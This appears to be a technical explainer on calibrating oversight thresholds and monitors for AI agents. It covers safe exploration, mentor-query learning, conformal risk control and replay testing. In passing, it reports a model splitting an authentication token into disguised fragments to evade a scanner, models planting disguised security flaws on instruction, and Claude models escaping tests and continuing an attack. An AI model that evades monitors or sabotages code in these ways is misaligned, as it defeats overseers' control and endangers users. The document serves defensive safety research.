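| Backup deleted | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The agent moves right by converting a batch. It can also move left by restoring a batch while the backup exists. It moves down by deleting the backup, and it can't move up. The limit on harm is 10, and the developer knows that each move changes harm by at most 2 points.

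The agent starts at the top left and measures a harm of 3. That leaves 7 points of room, enough for three moves, so from this one reading the agent can certify every state as safe except the bottom right, which is four moves away. An agent that checked only for safety could delete the backup immediately, because harm in the state below is at most 5. It could then never return to the top row, and finishing the job would take it to a harm of 11.

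SafeMDP keeps the agent in the top row, where it can convert all three batches and still undo them. If the developer gives the agent a way to make a fresh backup, it can also return safely from three states in the bottom row, so it may enter them without new evidence about harm.

Reachability would matter if harm with two batches converted were above the limit. The agent can't skip a batch, so it couldn't reach the state with three without exceeding the limit, however safe that state was. With SafeOpt, a developer could start a second search on the far side of an unsafe stretch, but in this case that would help only if somebody could place the agent in a state beyond the unsafe one.

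Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation of a rover on real Martian terrain, an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted nothing unsafe. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. Another version that kept the return condition but ignored the safety limit crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The researchers set the band's multiplier to a constant, as the drone researchers had, so the full guarantee did not apply to these results.

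*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. This removes the need for a norm bound, but the method still requires a safe seed, a known Lipschitz constant and a safe return. In a simulation on terrain from the same part of Mars, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing and broke no limits, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for a Gaussian process method. The paper also reports nearly three times as many certified states, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 cells in the 40-by-40 grid.

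For an AI agent, safe return would mean pausing before any action that the agent can't undo through steps already known to be safe. This rule is attractive because a developer can often tell whether an action is reversible without estimating how much harm it would do. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it chose to let Claude Code edit files in the project folder without a check.

But SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where every action leads, and a coding agent may not know that a script it is about to run deletes files. Returning to an earlier state also may not undo the harm. If an agent publishes a password, it can remove the page, but anyone who saw the password may still know it. And some jobs require an irreversible step, such as sending the email the user asked for, so an agent that always pauses before irreversible steps will keep asking about routine work.

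### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues drop the need for a way back and let the agent ask for help. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent gets a payoff μₜ, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on step t if it has avoided it so far. Its chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for both expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The total extra risk must therefore approach zero, not just the average per step.

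The agent never observes μₜ. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to think that an answer in one situation applies to another. Plaut and colleagues call this premise local generalization. If π(x′) is the mentor's action for input x′, then for any two inputs

| μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If an agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in x′, its chance of survival differs from what the mentor's own choice would give by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, copying adds at most one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe. L plays the same role as the Lipschitz constant in SafeOpt, with the practical advantage that the algorithm doesn't need to know its value. It only has to measure how far the present input is from earlier ones.

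### Why asking rarely can fail

Local generalization alone isn't enough to keep the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks the mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent would almost certainly not survive where the mentor certainly would.

To see why, suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a separate coin flip decides which. Asking in one section doesn't help the agent in any other, so it can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

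Local generalization limits how dangerous a wrong guess can be. With f sections, the risk is at most L/(2f) in the middle of a section and must fall to zero at its edges, which makes the average L/(4f). If L = 1 and the agent has 100 million steps, a million sections and 10,000 questions, it asks nothing in at least 99% of the sections and so guesses wrong on about 50 million steps. No single guess carries a risk above 1 in 2 million, but the risks add up to about 12, and the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 240,000.

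The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask in every section. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would be so mild that the agent would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving even if it were always wrong.

For an oversight threshold, the theorem means that a long run without an incident doesn't by itself justify letting an agent stop asking for review. Each unreviewed action might have a negligible severity score even though the actions together are almost certain to cause a disaster.

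### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The proof relies on a mentor whose answers follow no pattern from one section to the next. Real reviewers are more predictable. Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem covers mentors whose policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. If a reviewer approves every action whose risk score is below some cut-off, the VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off can block the lower-scoring of two actions and approve the higher-scoring one. In the coin-flip example, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

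A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are also smooth, meaning they don't concentrate on a few values. Without smoothness, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an opponent to choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. Cut-offs on a continuous score have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theorem covers a reviewer who uses a cut-off only if the inputs are smooth. Thousands of copies of one exploit would not be smooth. Plaut and colleagues show that agents can still succeed against an opponent with some classes of this kind, but it is not known whether they can with all of them.

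The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that got the answer wrong. Before acting, it also looks for earlier situations in which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If the nearest one is too far from the current situation, it asks the mentor.

The first part keeps mistakes rare, and the second limits the harm each one can do. If L = 0.01 and the agent makes 1,000 mistakes, each within 0.001 of a relevant answer, each mistake adds at most 0.00001 to the chance of catastrophe, and together they add at most 1%. The agent asks questions less often over time because each answer also covers nearby inputs, so a limited number of answers can cover a limited range of inputs.

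That number grows quickly with n, the number of features that describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps with a question is at most T^(−1/(4n+2)) after T steps. After a million steps, this bound is 10% for one feature and 72% for ten. With ten features, it would take 10⁴² steps to bring the bound down to 10%.

This theorem gives perhaps the most usable rule for review, which is that the AI should pause unless a reviewer has approved the same kind of action in a very similar situation. The score is the distance between the current situation and the nearest one where that kind of action was approved, and the oversight threshold is the greatest distance at which the AI may proceed without pausing. The developer can use the theory to set the threshold from T and n instead of loosening it until something fails.

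The difficulty is measuring similarity. The commands to delete "./build" and "/build" differ by one character, but the first removes a folder in the project and the second removes one at the root of the disk. Local generalization holds only if the measure treats them as very different. The guarantee also covers only how the agent performs relative to its mentor, so an agent that learns from tired reviewers could match them perfectly and still be dangerous.

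### Environments with no way back

In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states.

They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, no agent can tell which action is better. Some earlier work avoids the problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that chose the bad action would then get a perfect score, because nothing it did afterwards could change its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor on a separate run that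 begins where the agent started.

Their algorithm still queries the mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar, and at random times in familiar ones. The proof assumes that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar probabilities for the next state. Under this assumption, the total reward lost over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. Roughly, this is because an agent that strays from the mentor's path can lose at most one unit of reward per step, so the expected loss is at most T times the chance of straying. If the regret for avoiding catastrophe is 0.001 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 0.001 of reward per step on average.

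An agent that pauses in unfamiliar situations would handle the database job differently from one that follows the safe return rule. It could usually delete the backup without asking if reviewers had approved the deletion in nearly identical circumstances. It would pause for an unfamiliar command even if the command were easy to undo. The familiarity rule therefore allows routine irreversible work, but it relies much more on the measure of similarity. A cautious developer could apply both rules to the most damaging actions and only the familiarity rule to the rest.

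Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance, and its questions still become very frequent as the number of features grows. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. Developers of coding agents have records of past approvals, but many came from users who approved nearly everything.

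### Pausing when the outlook worsens

An agent can also use its predicted reward to decide when to ask for help. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes they could be as low as −D. After a long run of high rewards, the agent sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

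Suppose D is 99 and the agent expects a reward of 1 unless the worst happens, in which case it expects −99 forever. If the worst outcome has probability p, the predicted value is 1 − 100p. This reaches −1 when p is 2%, so the threshold amounts to pausing at a 2% chance of disaster.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also proved that it won't be the first to cause any new kind of event that is simple enough, meaning that a short program could recognise the event from the history so far. If deleting a production database is simple in this sense and no mentor has ever done it, the agent won't do it on its own initiative. But the proof applies to an idealised agent whose predictions no computer could calculate exactly.

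*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates that an agent using approximate predictions should add a margin of (D + 1)b to its threshold, where b bounds the total variation distance between the approximate and ideal predictions. With D = 99 and b = 0.01, the threshold rises from −1 to 0. With b = 0.02, it rises to 1, the highest value possible, and the agent hands over control at every step. A developer who wants the agent to guard against very large losses therefore needs extremely accurate predictions, but predictions are least likely to be accurate in unfamiliar situations.

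### Declining to act without a mentor

An agent may have no mentor, or its mentor may not answer in time. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can only abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The policy works well on a fully familiar input, and its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

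Their first theorem shows why the agent needs caution from the start. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard learning algorithms begin by trying every action once.

Safe exploration can be impossible when inputs are far from anything familiar. Suppose every input in a run of T steps is at distance T from anything familiar. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, it earns 1 − LT. Abstaining earns 0 in both and reveals nothing about which world the agent is in. If the agent ever commits, it may lose LT − 1 in a single step, and if it never commits, it may miss out on a total reward of T. No algorithm can keep its regret small compared with T in both worlds. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent has no choice but to abstain every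 time.

When some inputs are more familiar, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of steps. It always abstains outside this region. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. SafeOpt instead avoids a setting until the evidence shows that it is safe. Liaw and Plaut can allow early mistakes because losses inside the region are limited. With a million steps and L = 0.5, the radius is about 13.8, so a commit near the edge loses at most about 7 units on average.

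An AI agent following this approach would decline anything far from familiar work and act on the rest until results turn out badly. That is reasonable for a coding agent in a project where mistakes near the familiar cases waste a few minutes. It is a poor fit for weapons misuse, where even a familiar-looking request might do unacceptable harm. The radius also grows with T, so an agent that plans to run longer will accept larger losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every length of run.

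Abstaining is also safe only if doing nothing is harmless, which it wasn't for the half-migrated databases. An agent should therefore check how familiar a job is before starting it. If all its jobs are unfamiliar, it will refuse every one and learn nothing, unless a person or a test environment shows it what would have happened.

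## Calibration that accepts a chosen rate of failures

If people or a test environment can show what would have happened, a developer can choose a threshold without knowing how smoothly harm changes with the threshold. The usual approach, conformal calibration, uses labelled examples or observed outcomes to keep an error rate below a target. It guarantees only this limit on the failure rate, and the target must be above zero.

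### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a simple way to do this. Suppose a developer has n labelled examples of harmful requests and wants the system to miss at most a share α of such requests. They run the examples through the classifier and note the settings at which each one would get through. Let Lᵢ(s) be the loss from example i at setting s, which here is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The loss can also be a severity score, as long as it has a known maximum B. The developer then picks the loosest setting for which

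( L₁(s) + … + Lₙ(s) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If no setting qualifies, they use the strictest one. The expected loss on the next harmful request is then at most α.

The extra B in the formula is the worst possible loss, which the developer assumes for the next request because its actual loss is unknown. If the developer could see that request, they could choose the loosest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 requests was at most α. The new request's expected loss at that setting would also be at most α, provided it was equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The setting the developer actually chooses is at least as strict, because they assume the worst possible loss for the new request, and a stricter setting never raises the loss.

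With 199 recorded examples and a target of 5%, the rule allows nine misses, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The developer loosens the threshold as far as possible without missing more than nine. This uses only the recorded examples, so the tuning itself causes no harm in live use.

The rule can handle a sudden jump in harm, but only if somebody has already found the exploit that causes it and put it in the file. Suppose 20 of the 199 examples are copies of the exploit that starts to work at s = 0.5, and that just below that setting the threshold misses six of the others. The number of misses would jump from 6 to 26 at 0.5, so the developer would stop before reaching it, whereas SafeOpt with L = 20 went on to try 0.55.

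The method needs few assumptions. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), which improves on the basic rule, assumes that losses have a maximum, that stricter settings never increase the loss, and that the strictest setting always meets the target, much as SafeOpt assumes a safe seed. The examples and the new case must also be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A new kind of attack or a different mix of users breaks exchangeability, and the earlier results on shifted thresholds show how far error rates can then rise.

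The basic rule can fail badly if a stricter setting can do more harm, as it might when it interrupts an agent halfway through a job. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come as close to B as you like. They fix this by replacing each example's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but often makes the threshold far too strict. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example hardly changes the result. Monotone losses ensure stability, but some other losses have it too.

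### How many harmful examples it takes

If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the left-hand side of the formula is still 1/(n + 1) when the threshold catches every example. The developer therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 harmful examples, or 999 for a target of 0.1%. Harmless examples don't count towards this number. With the 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic collected for auto mode, the lowest possible target would be 1.9%.

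Somebody has to produce these failures. Testers can write harmful prompts to test for misuse without hurting anybody, but examples for a coding agent are as slow to collect as Anthropic's 52 were. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, finding 999 dangerous ones in live traffic means reviewing about 10 million actions.

Limiting the miss rate also doesn't limit total harm. If attackers send twice as many requests, harm doubles while the miss rate stays the same. A developer can use the same formula to limit harm directly, by labelling ordinary actions with the damage each would do if allowed. In the running example, the limit is 10 points per million actions. If no incident can do more than 5 points of damage, the developer needs at least 499,999 labelled actions. If the worst case is the disaster worth 5 million points, the developer needs about 500 billion.

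### A stricter version

The guarantee described so far holds on average over all the files of examples the developer might have collected. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to set a threshold for outlining polyps in the gut, aiming to miss 10% of each polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded it, partly because the researchers checked each threshold on only 781 other images.

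Suppose a developer's only file contains 999 harmful examples and the threshold is just strict enough to catch them all. If scores can take any value, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of being above the 0.1% target and a 5% chance of being above 0.3%.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, offer a stronger guarantee:

P( miss rate at the chosen setting ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

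The developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each setting, and picks the loosest setting where the bound is below α both there and at every stricter setting. Because the miss rate only rises as the threshold loosens, this rule can choose an unsafe setting only if the bound is wrong at the point where the true miss rate reaches α. The bound therefore only has to hold at that point, whereas SafeOpt needs a confidence band that holds everywhere at once.

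With no misses among the examples, this version requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the rule of three again. For a miss rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the developer needs 2,995 harmful examples, three times as many as before.

### Monitoring a model as it writes

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on monitors that check a language model's output while the model is producing it. At each step, a second model, called a verifier, estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the threshold to limit the false alarm rate, defined as the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags at any step.

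The first test used maths problems, with wrong answers counted as unsafe outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both versions kept false alarms within the target. They flagged wrong answers about halfway through on average, earlier than a more complex method that trains a separate statistical model for each step.

Even with a limit on false alarms, how many harmful outputs the monitor catches depends on the verifier. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all of a set of harmful single replies. With Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, as the verifier, detection stayed below 80% on conversations in which testers had tried to get harmful answers out of a model. A developer who reported only the false alarm guarantee could therefore be letting through more than a fifth of harmful outputs.

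Using a weaker signal to save computing also lowered detection. On Mistral's maths answers, with a false alarm target of about 30%, a specialised verifier caught more than 90% of the errors. The monitor caught only about half when it relied on Mistral's confidence in the words it generated, which takes almost no extra computing to measure.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried limiting the miss rate. They believe no existing monitoring tool for language models guarantees such a limit. The miss rate stayed at its target, but at low targets the false alarm rate was high. They tested this on maths, where wrong answers are far easier to collect than examples of a model giving real help with a weapon.

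### Adjusting strictness after each outcome

Labelled examples go out of date, so some methods adjust strictness in live use instead. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose one called Calibrated Collective Oversight. An agent suggests several actions and gives each a usefulness score U(a). One of them, a₀, is a harmless baseline such as doing nothing. A group of weaker models, the overseers, then score every action, and each action gets a penalty for how far its scores differ from the baseline's:

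Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(a₀)|

Here qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a. The system carries out the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ is now the strictness rather than the noise variance it stood for earlier. If λ is large enough, the system always chooses the baseline.

After each task, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the strictness:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

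where α is the target failure rate and η is the step size. Suppose η is 0.3 and α is 5%. A failure raises λ by 0.285 and a clean task lowers it by 0.015, so 19 clean tasks cancel out one failure. Strictness therefore stays level when exactly one task in 20 fails.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If strictness starts at λ₀ and ends at λ_T after T tasks, then

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT)

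Let λ̄ be the strictness above which the system always chooses the baseline. Once λ passes this level, failures stop and λ can't rise further, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η, provided that it didn't start above that. Therefore

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T

This bound holds even if an opponent chooses the tasks. It doesn't require exchangeability or smoothness, but the baseline must actually be harmless, and at least one overseer must score every other action differently from it. The last term covers failures while the system is still adjusting its strictness. If λ̄ is 3 above the starting point and η is 0.3, there could be up to 11 failures beyond the target share. That adds up to 3.7 percentage points to the failure rate over 300 tasks and up to 0.1 over 10,000.

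### The test on 300 coding tasks

Overman and Bayati tried the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three possible fixes with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix, disguised as an ordinary programming choice. The least thorough fix was always clean and served as the baseline. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the proposed fix and a few random files from the project. Nobody told them what kinds of flaw to expect.

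| Policy | Harmful fixes chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates matched their targets closely, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A developer who ignored them and randomly picked the thorough fix for one problem in 11, using the baseline for the rest, would expect 5% harmful fixes and 13.5% of problems solved, within a percentage point of what the method achieved. Even with poor overseers, the update rule can keep the failure rate at almost any target by choosing the baseline more often. How useful the system is at that rate depends on whether the overseers can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

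The rule kept the failure rate within about two points of the target even when the share of thorough fixes with planted flaws rose from 20% to 80% partway through. Under a simpler scheme, in which overseers voted and the system adjusted the number of votes needed, the failure rate went well above the target.

### Why the rule suits disasters poorly

The update rule raises λ only after a failure, and one failure may not raise it enough to prevent the next. Overman and Bayati give an example in which the harmful action looks so useful that the system keeps choosing it until λ has risen far enough. If λ must rise by 3, with a step size of 0.3 and a target failure rate of 1%, the system fails 11 times in a row. Starting λ at λ̄ would avoid these failures, but the developer would need to know λ̄ or an equally safe starting value.

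The rule also loosens after every clean task. If enough loosening leads to harm, the system will reach that point, fail, tighten, and drift back until it fails again. This is still the old method of loosening until something goes wrong, with a formula that keeps failures at a chosen rate. Setting α to zero doesn't solve the problem. The update is then η times the loss, which is never negative, so the rule can tighten but never loosen. A developer who started at a safe setting would stay there and learn nothing about looser ones.

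For a target of one failure in a million, each clean action would lower λ by 0.0000003. The system could run cleanly for millions of actions and then cause a disaster, after which λ would rise by only 0.3. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events" and recommend separate monitoring of individual actions for such events.

The rule also depends on people noticing failures. Random errors in the reports average out, and a delay of up to D tasks adds at most D failures to the bound, but a steady bias moves the true failure rate away from the target. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, the rule holds the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. Hardly anyone reports missed misuse, so the system could keep loosening oversight while harm rose.

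### Giving SafeOpt a failure budget

SAFE-BOCP, a 2023 method from Zhang and colleagues, applies a similar update to safe Bayesian optimization. It searches as SafeOpt does but adjusts the band's multiplier, β, during the search instead of fixing it in advance. It sets β from a running score of how far failures have exceeded the target, which it updates after each trial. A score of 0.5 gives a β of 0.67, and a score of 0.95 gives a β of 1.96. At 1 or above, β is infinite, so the search can try only the safe seed until the score falls.

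This method does not need a correct kernel or norm bound, but it still needs the seed. If readings are exact, the share of unsafe trials over the whole search is at most α for any harm function. If readings are noisy, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because the method counts any reading too close to the limit as a failure. The developer then needs a bound on how often large errors occur, or samples of the noise to estimate one from.

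Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial problem, using a kernel that made the harm function look smoother than it was. For much of the search, more than 30% of SafeOpt's trials so far had been unsafe, although it is designed to have none. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30% target throughout. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid norm bound, allowing failures gained very little. SafeOpt reached about 83% of the best possible result with no unsafe trials, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP at a 10% target.

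A budget counted in trials could allow many actions at unsafe settings when tuning an oversight threshold. With 50 trials and a 10% target, the search can try up to five unsafe settings. If each trial takes 100 million actions, users could be exposed to 500 million actions at settings above the limit, and the guarantee doesn't bound how far above.

### Limits that apply at every moment

A long-run average can also hide a bad start. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its medical assistant releases to fail an automatic check. A burst of failures in the first week breaks the contract even if the yearly average is within the limit.

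Their method tests every candidate threshold continuously, keeping a running total for each, like a gambler's bankroll. The total starts at 1. With a limit of 5% and a stake of 0.5, each answer that the threshold would release multiplies the total by 1.025 if the answer passes the check and by 0.525 if it fails. The average multiplier is 1 at a true failure rate of exactly 5% and below 1 at higher rates, so an unsafe threshold's total does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of this total ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, however often the developer looks at it.

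Once a threshold reaches that total, the method certifies it, and the system uses the loosest certified threshold. With δ at 0.05, the total has to reach 20, which takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 26 to the number of passes needed. Testing 15 thresholds at once raises the required total to at least 300, and reaching 300 takes 231 passes in a row. For a limit of 0.1% and a single threshold, even the largest possible stake requires 2,995 passes without a failure, the same as the rule of three.

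This process doesn't have to harm anybody, because the checker also judges answers that the system withholds. The developer can therefore test a looser threshold before using it. But if the checker is fast enough to run before release, the developer could just block whatever fails, so the method is most useful when the checker is too slow for that.

Khosravi and Huo replayed 480 streams of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields. Neither their method nor conformal risk control ever broke the limit, but conformal risk control released no answers in 26 of the 48 combinations of subject and limit. In the main comparison, their method released about 53% of answers on average. It also stayed within the limit when the researchers reordered questions to make them as difficult as possible for the methods, though in 9 of 16 such tests it did so by releasing nothing.

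The theorem is a little weaker than these results. It holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − 2δ, but allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the system releases more answers. It also assumes that answers with worse scores fail more often, that conditions don't drift too far, and that the checker gives a fixed verdict. Khosravi and Huo leave open what happens when the checker makes mistakes, as a language model judging another model's actions would.

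*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same kind of test as an alarm for agents that use tools. The threshold stays fixed, and the running total grows when the agent's risk exceeds the target. When the total reaches 1/δ, the system stops the agent or sends the case to a person. If the risk is acceptable, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ. The earlier trigger at three standard deviations has no such limit, because every new reading adds another chance of a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit how much harm the agent does before a true alarm.

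### Using the record of a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a safe starting point with conformal calibration. The developer has records from a safe policy and wants to try a bolder one. For each recorded action, the developer compares how often each policy would take it. If the safe policy runs a command on 1% of tasks and the new one would run it on 20%, any recorded harm from that command counts 20 times as much.

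The method then caps this ratio. With a cap of 5, the agent would run the command on about 5% of tasks. The developer raises the cap from a low value until the estimated failure rate, plus an allowance for the worst case, would exceed the target. The method needs a form of smoothness only in how the agent's own policy changes with the cap, which the developer can calculate. Prinster and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only average risk and depends on a stable mix of situations.

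This method doesn't fit a hard oversight threshold well. A hard threshold blocks every action above it, so the record contains no outcomes for the actions that a looser threshold would allow. No finite ratio can correct for the missing outcomes. The developer would have to let through a small random share of the actions it would otherwise block, and some of those would do harm.

### What each method assumes and allows

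| Method | What the developer must know | What it lets happen |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe seed and how fast harm can change | Harm up to the limit at each setting tried, and a small chance of an unsafe setting |
| Calibration from labelled examples | That new cases resemble the examples and stricter is never worse | A share α of harmful requests getting through |
| Collective oversight | A harmless baseline and the outcome of each task | Failures at rate α, plus extra ones at the start |
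| SAFE-BOCP | A safe seed and whether each trial was safe | Unsafe settings in a share α of trials |
| Anytime-valid control | A reliable checker, and that worse scores mean more failures | Failures up to rate α, plus a shrinking excess |

The conformal methods assume less than SafeOpt does about how harm changes with the threshold, but they either need failures as evidence or allow some in use. They are often the better choice for a coding agent whose mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to repair, because a developer can count those mistakes much more easily than justify the Lipschitz constant that SafeOpt requires.

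SafeOpt can become unsafe without warning if L is set too low, and so can a fixed threshold when new kinds of attack appear. The online rule corrects itself, but only after failures occur and someone notices them. A developer who can't accept even one such failure has to get evidence from somewhere other than live use and show that it applies to live use.

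## Learning about failures from sandboxes, replays and rare-event estimates

Developers who already run a check have some of this evidence in their logs. If the system recorded a score for every action, they can work out which actions a different threshold would have stopped without changing the live system.

### Replaying logged scores

Suppose a coding agent attempts ten actions, and the check blocks any that score above 0.6. The developer later learns what each allowed action did.

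| Score | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Outcome | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the harmful action without adding a false alarm. A threshold of 0.4 would also have blocked the harmless action that scored 0.44, without stopping any more harmful ones. These results are exact if the actions are unrelated, like questions from different chatbot users, because the log includes the outcome of every action a stricter threshold would newly block.

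For looser thresholds, the log gives only a range. A threshold of 0.7 would have let through one or two harmful actions, depending on whether the action that scored 0.66 was harmful. A threshold of 0.8 would have let through one to three, and having no check at all would have let through one to four.

To narrow that range, someone has to judge what the blocked actions would have done, by reading them or running them in a copy of the project. This is slow but harmless. In the earlier example, loosening from s = 0.4 to s = 0.5 let through another 1,000 actions per million, and one in 5,000 of those caused an incident. To show that the rate was below one in 5,000, by the rule of three, a reviewer would have to judge about 15,000 blocked actions and find none that would have caused an incident. Collecting that many would take 15 million actions of ordinary traffic.

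The reviewer also has to be very accurate. A reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would report about five false incidents for every real one. Those false reports would only make the developer too cautious, but missing real incidents could lead the developer to choose an unsafe threshold.

### When the agent reacts to the check

Replaying scores also assumes that blocking an action would not have changed what the agent did next. If all ten actions came from one session, blocking the one that scored 0.52 might have led the agent to try the same thing in a form that scored 0.45. The replay would still count the harm as prevented.

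OpenAI saw its long-running model do something like this. A scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions because the attempt contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. If OpenAI had logged the first attempt before installing the scanner, running the scanner on that log would have suggested that the scanner worked.

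Even a small change in the threshold can make much of a log unusable in this way. If a new threshold changes 1% of decisions, a session of 100 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one changed decision. Everything the agent did after the first changed decision is poor evidence of what it would have done under the new threshold.

A developer can instead restart the agent from a recorded situation and let it respond to the new check. OpenAI did this to test its new safeguards, but notes that the model might not misbehave in the same way each time, partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A rerun without a failure may therefore mean only that the agent never tried the dangerous action. If the agent tries it in four of ten reruns and the safeguards stop two of those attempts, the miss rate is 50%. A developer who divided the two misses by all ten reruns would report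 20%.

Rerunning a situation many times can also show that a good first outcome was luck. In one of the 2026 incidents in which Claude models got out of their tests, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of that incident, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

### Planted attacks

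Logs contain few dangerous actions, so developers also insert some. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions to test Claude Code's auto mode. It shared the attacks that got through with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to.

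The reported fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both sets together, so some of it could come from attacks Anthropic had already seen. On the held-out set alone, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 12% of that set too, its new miss rate would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

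So most of the improvement probably carries over to new attacks, at least when the same testers write them.

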